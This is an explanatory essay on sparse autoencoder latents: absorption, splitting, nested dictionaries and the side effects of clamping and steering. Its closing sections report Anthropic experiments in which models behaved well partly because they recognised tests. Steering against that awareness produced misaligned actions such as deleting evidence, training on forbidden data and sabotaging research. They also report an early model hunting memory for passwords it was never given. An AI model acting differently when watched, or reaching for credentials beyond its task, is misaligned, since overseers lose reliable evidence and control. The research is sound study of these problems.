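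The reconstruction error is zero for all three words, so keeping it has the same effect as dropping it. Recomputing it after a clamp to 0 or 1 doesn't help either, because the encoder returns exactly the activations that the experimenter set and the new error is again zero. (With the target of −1, as with any negative target, recomputing would never converge.) A check for large errors would not detect a problem, because the SAE reconstructs every vector in these cases perfectly.

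All these clamps set the latent's coefficient exactly, but ablating either latent fails Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention on the concept "starts with S". Ablating the general latent doesn't set the concept on "short" at all. Ablating the specific latent does, but it is fat-handed, because it also removes other things that could affect the outcome. The second ablation of latent 1085 avoided this problem by using the probe to separate the S part from the rest, since the SAE's own directions would not have been enough.

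How much absorption distorts a result depends on the experiment. If a researcher ablates the general latent to test whether a model relies on a concept, and specific latents have absorbed the concept on a fifth of the words, the average effect will be about a fifth too small. If the researcher tests only an absorbed word, they might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

Raising a general latent is safer on text unrelated to the concept. On "dog" it adds only the concept. At high strengths, the doubling on "short" hardly matters either. With a target of 10, for example, the first coordinate becomes 11 on that word and 10 elsewhere. Demonstrations in the style of Golden Gate Claude are therefore unlikely to reveal absorption in the latent they raise.

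Raising a specific latent also raises any general feature it has absorbed. Clamping the "short" latent to 10 on "dog" gives $(10, 10)$, which pushes the model strongly towards "starts with S" as well. The bridge latent could likewise have absorbed part of a more general concept, such as "famous landmark", in which case the clamp would have strengthened both. Nobody seems to have tested this for Claude.

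The illustration idealizes the general latent by giving it a decoder direction that matches the concept perfectly. The decoder direction of latent 6510 has a similarity of only 0.52 with the probe, so most of a push along it goes in other directions. Some of this mismatch may come from the probe rather than the SAE, because a probe learns whatever direction best separates the words, which may not be exactly the direction the model uses.

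### Replacing one letter with another

Chanin and colleagues also ran a clamping experiment on real words, in which they tried to make the model name a wrong first letter by editing two latents at once. They set the latent for the true letter to zero, and the latent for a randomly chosen new letter to its average activation on words that begin with that letter. Then they measured how much the probability of the true letter fell and how much the probability of the new letter rose.

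With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, the edit often replaced the letter. But results for individual words differed widely from the averages. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

Absorption would produce results like these. An edit meant to turn the S of "snake" into a D uses one clamp to remove the S and a second to add a D. On "short" the first clamp does nothing, so the activation contains both letters at about their normal strength, and the model may well still answer S. Edits also worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, which fits the higher absorption rates of the wider dictionaries.

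The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the researchers did not report results separately for words with and without absorption. Information about the S that remains in the frozen error could also preserve the true letter. Absorption can't be the only influence on the results, because it becomes rarer as more latents are active, yet the edits worked best at a moderate 75 to 150 active latents per token. The researchers note that the SAEs with the most successful edits also tended to have latents with higher F1 scores. Comparing edits on absorbed and unabsorbed words that begin with the same letter would test the effect of absorption more directly.

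### Whether the label is at fault

Latent 6510 may only be mislabelled. In the comments on a blog post that summarises the paper, also titled *A is for Absorption*, a reader asked why absorption should count as a defect. If a latent is active on words that start with "e" except "elephant", then "starts with 'e' and not 'elephant'" is its correct description, and the fault lies with the method that labelled it.

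The new label better describes when the latent is active, but it doesn't describe what a clamp does, because the encoder and the decoder have separate weights. Joseph Bloom, who supervised the research, pointed out in the same discussion that a latent can detect "starts with S, but not snake" and still add plain "starts with S" to the activation. In the illustration, the encoder vector $(1, -1)$ contains the exception but the decoder direction $(1, 0)$ does not, so raising the latent on "dog" adds only the letter S.

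Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that even when the reconstruction is exact, two latents can share a decoder direction and never be active on the same input, while two others can have perpendicular directions and always be active together in a fixed ratio. Adding a constant multiple of the first pair's shared direction therefore has the same effect whichever latent it came from, but ablating one of them affects different inputs from ablating the other.

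A more careful version of the objection would give each latent two labels, one for what activates it and one for what it adds. The general latent would then be "active on S words except 'short'; adds S", and the specific latent "active on 'short'; adds S and the rest of the word". These labels correctly predict every row of the table, so labelling is part of the problem. But an experimenter who knows both labels still can't remove only the S from "short" by ablating either latent. Clamping the general latent would be clean only if the target were "the S that no other latent supplies", which is a quantity in the dictionary that the language model need not represent.

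*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that calling latents that merge correlated concepts errors requires saying what the SAE was supposed to recover. The same applies to absorption. The model seems to use the same direction for "short" as for other S words, which counts against the view that the dictionary is right and that the model treats "short" as a single thing that includes its first letter. A probe trained on many different words finds the S direction in "short", where it is a small part of latent 1085, and the model's answer depends on that part and hardly at all on the rest. This evidence comes from one latent in one dictionary, and other cases of absorption could turn out differently.

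Better labels also require someone to find the exceptions. For spelling, a word list is enough. Barez and colleagues' general method is to look for inputs on which a probe responds strongly, the latent doesn't, and the direction of another active latent aligns with the probe. But training a probe requires labelled examples, which are much harder to collect for something like deception. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* gives the example of a latent that seems to represent deceptive behaviour but doesn't activate on deception on Mondays.

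The post tries to find such cases in Gemma without labels by searching for pairs of latents that are never active on the same token but have similar effects on a later SAE when ablated. In theory an absorbed pair should fit this description, since both latents add the general concept. In practice the measure did not correlate strongly with what looked like absorption on inspection. Some pairs seemed unrelated, and others turned out to be active together on a suitable prompt. The method can also pick out latents for two single words, such as "Barack" and "Obama", which are never active on the same token but naturally have similar effects. It misses absorbed pairs if the later SAE has absorbed the same concept in the same way, because the two latents then no longer affect any latent in common.

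## Concepts spread over many latents, and dictionaries built to prevent it

Under absorption, a general latent still exists but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Feature splitting can remove the general latent entirely, because a larger dictionary replaces it with several narrower ones. In the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude, one latent stood for San Francisco. The 4-million-latent dictionary had two such latents and the 34-million-latent one had eleven, all with similar decoder directions. Gemma's separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L" are another example of splitting.

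Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones missed. For example, Claude's two larger dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes that has no counterpart in the smallest. But *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent old concepts more sparsely.

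### Clamping one latent of a family, or all of them

After a split, the narrower latents still carry the general concept. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. All three decoder directions then include the direction for "punctuation mark", so raising the comma latent also raises "punctuation mark", but ablating the comma latent removes the general concept only at commas.

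Clamping the whole family has its own risks. Suppose eleven latents have the directions $d_i = (g + s_i)/\sqrt{2}$, where $g$ is the shared concept, $s_i$ is what is particular to latent $i$, and all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. Clamping one silent latent to 10 adds about 7 along $g$ and 7 along $s_i$. Clamping all eleven to 10 adds

$$10 \sum_{i=1}^{11} d_i = \frac{10}{\sqrt{2}} \Big( 11\, g + \sum_{i=1}^{11} s_i \Big),$$

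which is about 78 along $g$ and 23 in the other directions combined. The mixture is purer, because the particular parts don't line up, but the push along $g$ is eleven times as large and could easily break the model. Dividing the target by eleven fixes the size. Even so, the model receives a little of eleven different subjects at once, which ordinary text would rarely produce.

Ablating the whole family removes $g$ wherever one of the latents supplied it, but it also removes the particular parts, so the model loses "comma" along with "punctuation mark". The experimenter must also have found every member of the family. *SAEBench* notes of its own tests that ablation removes a concept completely only if it covers all the latents that carry it, whereas raising a few important latents can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

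One of those tests extends the experiment with professors and nurses. It ablates a fixed number of latents, usually 20, and measures how much a biased classifier's accuracy on the profession recovers. For most SAE designs, accuracy recovered less as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. This decline persisted across a range of ablation sizes, which suggests that concepts had become spread over more latents.

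Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tried to recover the latents that a concept is spread over when steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Like several existing methods, theirs adds a vector built from many latents rather than clamping them. The existing methods rank latents by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples, then take the top of the list. Liu and colleagues found that some low-ranked latents were well aligned with a probe for the target behaviour, which they attribute to splitting. Their method instead fills part of the list with close neighbours of the top latents, weighted by cosine similarity.

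This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was on the task of making Llama's answers less toxic. With the existing methods, lengthening the list eventually stopped helping or made steering worse. Similar directions are a useful but weak guide to which latents belong together.

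### Absorption by latents that only overlap with the concept

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a messier arrangement than the example of "short" suggests, where a word that starts with S takes over part of the general S latent. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, they treat a concept as a set of inputs and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a latent. They did this for 36 SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, half Top-K and half ReLU, on 168,964 tokens sorted by first letter.

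They count absorbed tokens much as Chanin and colleagues did, but require another active latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction, instead of measuring the effect of an ablation. In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents and 20 to 40 active per token, the average absorption rate was 22 to 32%. In the SAE with 40 active latents, about 79 latents absorbed tokens of each letter, and 26 of them accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Most stood for a word or a stem, often together with its translations, such as one that covers "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". Ablating that latent to remove an initial L would also damage "aime" and "amor", which don't start with L.

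In a smaller SAE, latent 3477 detects initial S fairly well but misses 682 of the test tokens. Other latents absorb 486 of these, with latent 2108 absorbing 306. Latent 2108 is active on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it activates on start with S. Tokens like "stasis" both start with S and contain "st", and on these the SAE uses only the "st" latent.

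Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorbing latents are not children of the general one. They report that 99.99% of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found are neither broader nor narrower than the letter's main latent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they select absorbing latents for being active where the main latent is silent, which already makes it unlikely that the tokens that activate one latent include all those that activate the other. By this test even the "short" latent would not count as a child of the S latent, although every "short" starts with S. Better evidence is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens don't start with the letter.

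Absorption explains only some of a latent's misses. Each letter's latent was the most selective one that covered at least 70% of the letter, and 19% of the tokens these latents missed were absorbed. In the sparser Top-K SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 latents, absorption accounted for 50 to 71% of the main latents' misses. Many other misses occur because the model represents the letter weakly. Of 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix *ber-* that a probe detected and the main latent missed, only one was absorbed. When a clamp has no effect on such words, there may be little for it to remove.

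In the Top-K SAEs, the main latent is often inactive because stronger latents fill the K places. With K = 20, its value before the Top-K selection was positive on 85 to 96% of the tokens where only a narrower latent was active, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. An experimenter could therefore use this value to find tokens where the letter is present but clamping the main latent to zero would change nothing.

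Allowing more latents to be active at once makes the general latent miss fewer words, but also makes it less specific. In the 65,000-latent Top-K SAEs, the probability that the letter's main latents were active when a narrower latent was active rose from 0.41 with 40 active latents per token to 0.91 with 160 and 0.99 with 640. At 640, however, the first main latent was active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters. Ablating it would miss few S words, but would also affect words that start with about eight other letters.

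### Three things that papers call absorption

*HiPACE* separates three questions that researchers have asked under the name of absorption:

| Notion | Question |
|---|---|
| Subset skipping | Does a latent stay silent on some members of its concept? |
| Activity on one input | Does the SAE activate a specific latent on this particular input? |
| Structure of the dictionary | Does the dictionary contain a direction for the general concept? |

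The first-letter measurements concern subset skipping. *HiPACE* mainly studies the structure of the dictionary. In the process it describes, a general direction replaces the specific ones, which is the reverse of what happens with "short".

Suppose "apple", "banana" and "pear" have the directions $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ stands for "fruit", $r_i$ for what is particular to each fruit, and all these vectors are perpendicular with length 1. If $k$ fruits are present, an SAE can use $k$ specific latents and reconstruct everything, at a sparsity cost of $\lambda k$. Or it can use one latent for "fruit", at a cost of $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general latent is at least as cheap when

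$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, an SAE restricted to these two options would represent "fruit" and leave the differences between the fruits in the error term, so there would be no apple latent to clamp.

Evidence for the theory from real models is mixed. *HiPACE* tested it on SAEs of the small model Pythia-160M, using word families from the lexical database WordNet. The preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, when the test required −0.6 or lower, largely because the measure depended on family size. *HiPACE* then developed a measure based on decoder directions and, without changing it further, applied it to new families. The correlations were −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11, both in the predicted direction, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them.

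They also added these directions to the model's activations. Adding either the general direction or a specific one raised the model's preference for the general category by a median of 0.0523 logits, while random directions had almost no effect. Both directions evidently push the model towards "fruit", but the test could not show that either one isolates the general concept.

### When two dictionaries have the same latent

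If splitting and absorption depend on the dictionary, a clamp that works in one SAE may not work on the latent with the same label in another. Suvorikova and colleagues measure fractional matches between the latents of two dictionaries. They give each latent a mass equal to its average squared activation, then calculate how to move the mass of one dictionary onto the other, favoring moves between latents that are active on the same inputs at similar relative strengths.

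Two SAEs that differed only in their random initialization each had a latent active on "mom", "dad" and "my". Whether these count as the same latent depends on which one we start from, because 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's mass. The second latent also represented things that other latents represented in the first SAE.

They also derive a limit on how similar the effects of ablating two latents can be. If the output depends linearly on the activation, this similarity equals the similarity of the latents' activations multiplied by a cosine, so it can't exceed the similarity of the activations. If a latent splits into narrower ones with the same decoder direction, and one of them receives a quarter of the original's mass, the activations of that narrower latent and the original have a similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. The effects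 of ablating them therefore have a similarity of at most 0.5.

The experiments compared SAEs of equal size, so they did not test splitting directly. Across six combinations of model and dictionary size, the lowest-mass latents, which together held 10% of the total mass, accounted for 28 to 40% of the mismatch between dictionaries. Latents for rare subjects, such as a single landmark, probably belong to this group, so the results of clamping them may depend more on the particular training run than the results of clamping most other latents.

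### Training nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed a type of SAE to keep general latents intact. They call it a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and training requires several reconstructions of each activation: one from the first $m_1$ latents alone, another from the first $m_2$, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Apart from a standard auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the errors,

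$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 .$$

The Gemma dictionaries combine this loss with a Batch Top-k encoder. The early latents have to reconstruct every input without the later ones, which favours general concepts. If an early S latent did not activate on "short", the reconstructions of "short" that use only the early latents would lack the S, even if a later latent supplied it in the full reconstruction.

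The two-latent proof from Chanin and colleagues shows how strong this protection is. There, absorption of degree $\delta$ cost nothing in reconstruction and reduced the sparsity penalty by $\lambda\delta$ whenever both concepts were present. Now require the general latent to reconstruct the input by itself as well. On inputs with both concepts, it supplies only $(1-\delta)\,g$, and the squared error grows by $\delta^2$. The net change in the loss on such inputs is

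$$\delta^2 - \lambda\delta ,$$

which is smallest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best degree of absorption falls from 1 to 0.05. So nesting removes most of the absorption in this example, but not quite all of it. It also helps only if some $m$ falls between the two latents. Without such a boundary, training never requires the general latent to work without the specific one. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed boundaries and boundaries drawn at random during training.

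On artificial data with a tree of concepts, an ordinary SAE absorbed general concepts, as in the earlier toy model. In the Matryoshka SAE, the general latents stayed active, and the learned directions matched the true ones with little overlap. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words and names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words and names no longer responded to it.

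### Measuring partial absorption

*SAEBench* compares Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs. To include latents that are only partly silent, it replaces the original yes-or-no count with a fraction. Let $p$ be the direction of the first-letter probe, and let $M$ and $A$ be the amounts that the letter's main latents and the absorbing latents contribute along it:

$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{A}{A + M},$$

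where $a_i$ is a latent's activation. If the main latents are silent, as on "short", the score is 1. If they contribute 0.3 and other latents 0.2, it is 0.4. The score is zero if the main latents supply everything the activation contains along $p$. The final result is the average over all tokens whose letter the probe identifies correctly.

Because this metric doesn't involve ablation, it also works in late layers, but it no longer shows whether the model uses what the absorbing latents contribute. The score also depends on which latents count as absorbing. The settings printed in *SAEBench* count any active latent with a positive contribution, however small, so a letter spread over many latents that each contribute little would get a high score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute stricter thresholds to the same benchmark, so the printed settings may not be the ones used to produce its results.

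The choice of threshold may explain a disagreement about ReLU SAEs. *SAEBench* ranks them worst on absorption, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues found rates of at most 7.8%. In the sparser ReLU SAEs, the main latents for a letter were active on only 9 to 70% of that letter's tokens, so no latent really represented the letter. A strict count gives a low absorption rate for these SAEs because no single latent takes over the remaining tokens.

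Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. *SAEBench* reports a 30 to 40% advantage for hierarchical designs on absorption and on the test that removes an unwanted signal such as gender. As dictionaries grew, scores worsened only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs but more for the other designs. The advantage was clearest with 40 to 200 active latents per token. With more than 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the other designs.

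The drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is somewhat worse reconstruction. With fewer than 100 active latents, they ranked fifth of the seven designs, behind Batch Top-k, Top-k, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. The differences became small between 100 and 500 active latents. For a clamp with a frozen error, the larger error matters only if it contains more of the concept.

*HiPACE* argues that this improvement is limited to subset skipping. HiPACE's theory predicts that if the first latent in the nested order represents "fruit", the SAE will drop the details of a fruit once $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2$. In the example with three fruits, this lowers the threshold from 0.375 to 0.25. Protecting the general latent could therefore make the specific ones disappear at a lower $\lambda$, although this prediction assumes that the first latent represents "fruit". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse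 Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same useful latents.

### Whether less absorption makes clamps more precise

The closest evidence comes from three other tests in *SAEBench*, and Matryoshka SAEs did best on all of them. The first removes an unwanted signal from a classifier. The second ablates the latents for one class of text and checks whether probes for the other classes still work. The third, RAVEL, changes a fact that a language model associates with a city or a person. For example, it replaces some latent values on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. RAVEL's score averages how well the intended change works and how well other facts are preserved.

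RAVEL also includes a rare comparison of ways to handle the error term. Adding the original error back often lowered the score by about 0.02, so *SAEBench* leaves the error out of this test. A plausible reason for the drop is that the error from "Paris" still contains some information about France.

These results fit the idea that less absorption leads to cleaner interventions, but they compare whole SAE designs. Nested training also changes splitting, reconstruction and how general the latents are, and any of these changes could be responsible. Scores on RAVEL and the test with several classes were also highest with more than 400 active latents, where absorption is low but single latents can cover many concepts. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage at removing unwanted signals.

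No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of absorption on clamping. One could test this by ablating the S latent in an ordinary SAE and in a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents and similar reconstruction error. If absorption is the cause, the Matryoshka SAE should do better mainly on words like "short", where the ordinary SAE's latent is inactive, and the two SAEs should do about equally well on words like "snake", where both latents are active.

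## Anthropic's test of 29 bias features, and later reports from developers

RAVEL tests for side effects on closely related facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, but clamps can also affect subjects much further from their target. In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, which seems to be the first systematic measurement of such off-target effects.

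### Every latent on every test

The researchers chose 29 latents from the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Most concerned social bias or politics, such as ageism, racism, left-wing ideology and political neutrality, but a few, including one for Asian food, had little to do with either. The researchers ran the same tests on all 29. They used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and PubMedQA (questions on biomedical research) to measure whether the model was still competent, and BBQ to measure nine kinds of social bias. They also used questions written by a language model to elicit opinions on abortion and immigration.

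The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers estimated each answer's probability from how often the model gave it. If an answer has a probability of 0.5, this estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 10} \approx 0.16$, or 16 percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 questions would reduce the error to about half a point. Durmus and colleagues nevertheless saw fluctuations in their curves and list this noise among the study's limitations.

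Durmus and colleagues set the strength with a steering factor between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary. They describe the method as adding a constant in the latent's direction, but for details they refer to Templeton and colleagues, who clamped the latent instead. The difference is clearest at a factor of 0, where adding changes nothing but clamping ablates the latent. Durmus and colleagues treat 0 as the unsteered baseline, which is correct only for adding. A gender latent is probably active on questions about gender, so ablating it would not give a neutral baseline.

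Steering between −5 and 5 reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU only slightly. Beyond that range accuracy fell sharply, and results on PubMedQA were similar. The researchers were surprised to find the same safe range for all 29 latents. This suggests that the loss of ability depends mainly on the strength of the steering rather than on what the latent represents.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of the decline in their *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" at 5, it gave one ending, with "she", and added remarks about women in nursing. At 12, it talked about women in elementary teaching and did not complete the sentence.

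### Intended and unintended changes

Raising the gender-bias-awareness latent from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the latent isn't necessarily active on text about age. The increase in gender bias may be surprising given the latent's label, but Durmus and colleagues suggest that the steered model overemphasised gender. They also note that their automatic labels describe the topic of the text that activates a latent, not whether the latent increases or decreases bias.

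The political latents had larger effects. Over the same range, an anti-abortion latent raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a latent for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47. But the anti-abortion latent also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the latent chosen for immigration raised it by only 3.9. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

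The political neutrality latent raised anti-immigration answers even more, by 24 points. It also moved anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpret as neutrality on the issue. If the model initially chose anti-immigration answers about a quarter of the time, losing its preference would raise that share to about half. The anti-abortion latent may therefore have weakened the model's existing preference on immigration without creating a preference for anti-immigration answers.

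Two other latents, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", lowered bias scores on all nine of BBQ's dimensions. Raising the second from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality latent reduced accuracy somewhat. One possible reason is that it makes the model noncommittal. This would improve answers to the many BBQ questions that give too little information, where the correct choice is that the answer is unknown, but worsen answers to questions that the text does answer.

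### The same test with prompts

The researchers also tried to influence the answers with ordinary prompts. They wrote five for each topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and measured the answers on both topics. The appendix by Durmus and colleagues gives the results:

| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
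| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Balanced on immigration | 50.7% | 24.2% |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

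Switching from the generally supportive abortion prompt to the generally opposed one changed abortion answers by 70 points and immigration answers by 35, or 50% as much. For the anti-abortion latent, the ratio is 43% (21.6 to 50), so the two methods spill over to a similar degree in this comparison. But the result depends heavily on the prompts' wording, since the ratio is only 14% with the two strongly worded abortion prompts.

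The balanced, cautious and strongly opposed immigration prompts all produced about 51% anti-abortion answers, although prompts about abortion itself could raise the figure to 83%. If hostility to immigration had carried over to abortion, the more strongly opposed prompts should have produced more anti-abortion answers. The constant figure near 50% looks more like a loss of preference.

### Five explanations for the side effects

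A latent for opposition to abortion could change answers about immigration for several reasons, the simplest being a wrong label. The appendix describes the immigration latent more narrowly than its short name suggests, as active on the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers. People who reject this idea also write about it, so raising the latent may bring up the subject without taking a side. The anti-abortion latent's label, by contrast, may be too narrow, because the latent could represent conservative politics in general.

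The latents may divide the concepts badly even if the descriptions of what activates them are correct. The anti-abortion latent may have absorbed part of a general conservative concept, in which case its decoder direction adds both. Opposition to immigration may be split among many latents, so that raising one has little effect.

The overlap could also lie in the model itself. Because of superposition, the anti-abortion latent's decoder direction may overlap with the direction that later layers treat as opposition to immigration, even if the SAE has found exactly the direction that the model uses for abortion.

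A fourth possibility is that the model has learned an association between views on abortion and views on immigration. Many writers who oppose abortion also want less immigration, so later layers may infer one view from the other. The change in immigration answers would be an off-target effect in practice, but the clamp would not be fat-handed, because it would have set the right concept and the change would result from that concept.

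Finally, the values may be too far from those the model normally produces. Durmus and colleagues mention that adding a constant can create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. They also applied steering to the user's question, as Templeton and colleagues had done with the bridge latent. They suggest trying to rescale only latents that are already active, remove a direction completely, or edit one latent only when another is active.

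MMLU scores hardly changed between −5 and 5, so the side effects in that range don't come from a general collapse of the model's abilities. Comparing −5 with 5 also cancels any damage that is the same in both directions. The prompt results show that the two topics can influence each other without any SAE. This makes an association plausible but doesn't show that the latent works in the same way. Absorption, overlap and association all predict the results for the anti-abortion latent equally well.

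Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" suggests a way to separate them. The experimenter would train a probe for opposition to immigration to find $v$, project $v$ out of the latent's decoder direction, and steer with what remains. A second run would use a direction for opposition to abortion found without an SAE, and a third would use random vectors of the same length. The predicted effects on immigration answers are:

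| Explanation | Decoder direction without $v$ | Abortion direction found without an SAE | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption by the latent | None | None | None |
| Overlap between the model's directions | None | Present | None |
| Association in later layers | Present | Present | None |
| Values out of range | Present | Present | Present |

The second run needs carefully chosen examples. If most of the anti-abortion texts come from conservative writers, the direction will include their other views. The experimenter would need anti-abortion texts by people who favour immigration, and the reverse. The results may also be mixtures, in which case each control would reduce the effect without removing it.

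The label needs a separate check. If the latent is active on conservative texts that never mention abortion, its label is too narrow. If it is inactive on those texts but clamping it still changes the answers, the label describes its activity correctly, and something other than a narrow label explains the change.

Durmus and colleagues ran none of these controls. They studied 29 latents out of millions, and their multiple-choice tests capture little of how people use a model. They conclude that steering with latents may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

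### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic did use random latents as a control the following year. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which describes the new model's abilities and safety tests, discusses concerns about evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it notices the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

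The researchers steered against 14 directions at every token. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They scaled the SAE directions to a common length, then also steered against ten random latents at that length.

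The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model said it might be in a test in over 80% of them and never did the wrong thing. Steering against any of the 14 directions made such remarks significantly rarer. Some directions also led to misaligned actions, in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. The random latents reduced the remarks by less and produced no misaligned actions.

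This is good evidence that a large push alone does not cause the misbehaviour. But ten random latents are a small sample. If one latent in ten could cause misaligned actions at this strength, a random sample of ten would include none of them with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

Comparison with random latents also can't establish whether the awareness latents carry something else that matters. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case steering against it would reduce both. It considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the latents seem to concern ethics. But Durmus and colleagues had found that the texts that activate a latent are an uncertain guide to what it does. The words that a latent promotes in the output are more informative, since they depend on the decoder direction.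 The latent for "fake or suspicious content" promotes "fraud" and "suspicious", among other words, so steering against it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing whether or not it suspects a test.

In one longer scenario, with this latent suppressed, the model trained on user data marked as forbidden and wrote that doing so violated the policy. It evidently still knew the rule existed, though it may have given the rule less weight. A better control would steer against wrongdoing latents unrelated to tests, or project a wrongdoing direction out of the awareness latents.

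Steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero on prompts about financial crimes. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the steered model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic left out transcripts that a classifier marked as nonsensical, so the rates cover only coherent runs.

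### Contrastive vectors in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the awareness experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with only contrastive vectors, and reported the results in a February 2026 system card. The researchers built the new controls from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls are a fairer comparison than random latents because they were constructed the same way as the vectors being tested.

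One of the four vectors, which contrasted testing with an ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Scores on two biology tasks from the benchmark LAB-Bench did not change significantly, so general damage to the model's capabilities is a less likely explanation. Anthropic also suggests that the thought "this may be a test" could be part of how the model recognises misuse, even outside tests.

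The researchers then checked whether steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested. They applied an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, to transcripts of a blackmail scenario. Steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested. The oracle's descriptions indicated that unstated awareness became less common but remained fairly common.

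Clamping an SAE latent could likewise stop the model from mentioning a concept that survives in the error term or in other latents.

In an April 2026 system card, Anthropic describes a version of the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview that again used contrastive vectors and neutral pairs. The results were similar, with the largest effect on cooperation with misuse. Anthropic doesn't say why it replaced the latents, but contrastive vectors suit a case like this because the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for and could write examples of it.

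In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words.

### A latent for risky code that caused refusals

Other Mythos Preview experiments did use SAE latents, and in one clear case a latent's label didn't predict the effect of steering. An early version of the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and tokens that nobody had given it, and a latent labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. The label might suggest that raising the latent would produce more risky code.

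Raising the latent strongly suppressed the search. The model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Lowering the latent also reduced the search, but in this case the model never considered looking through the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. A researcher who measured only how often the model searched for passwords would have seen a reduction in both cases and missed this difference.

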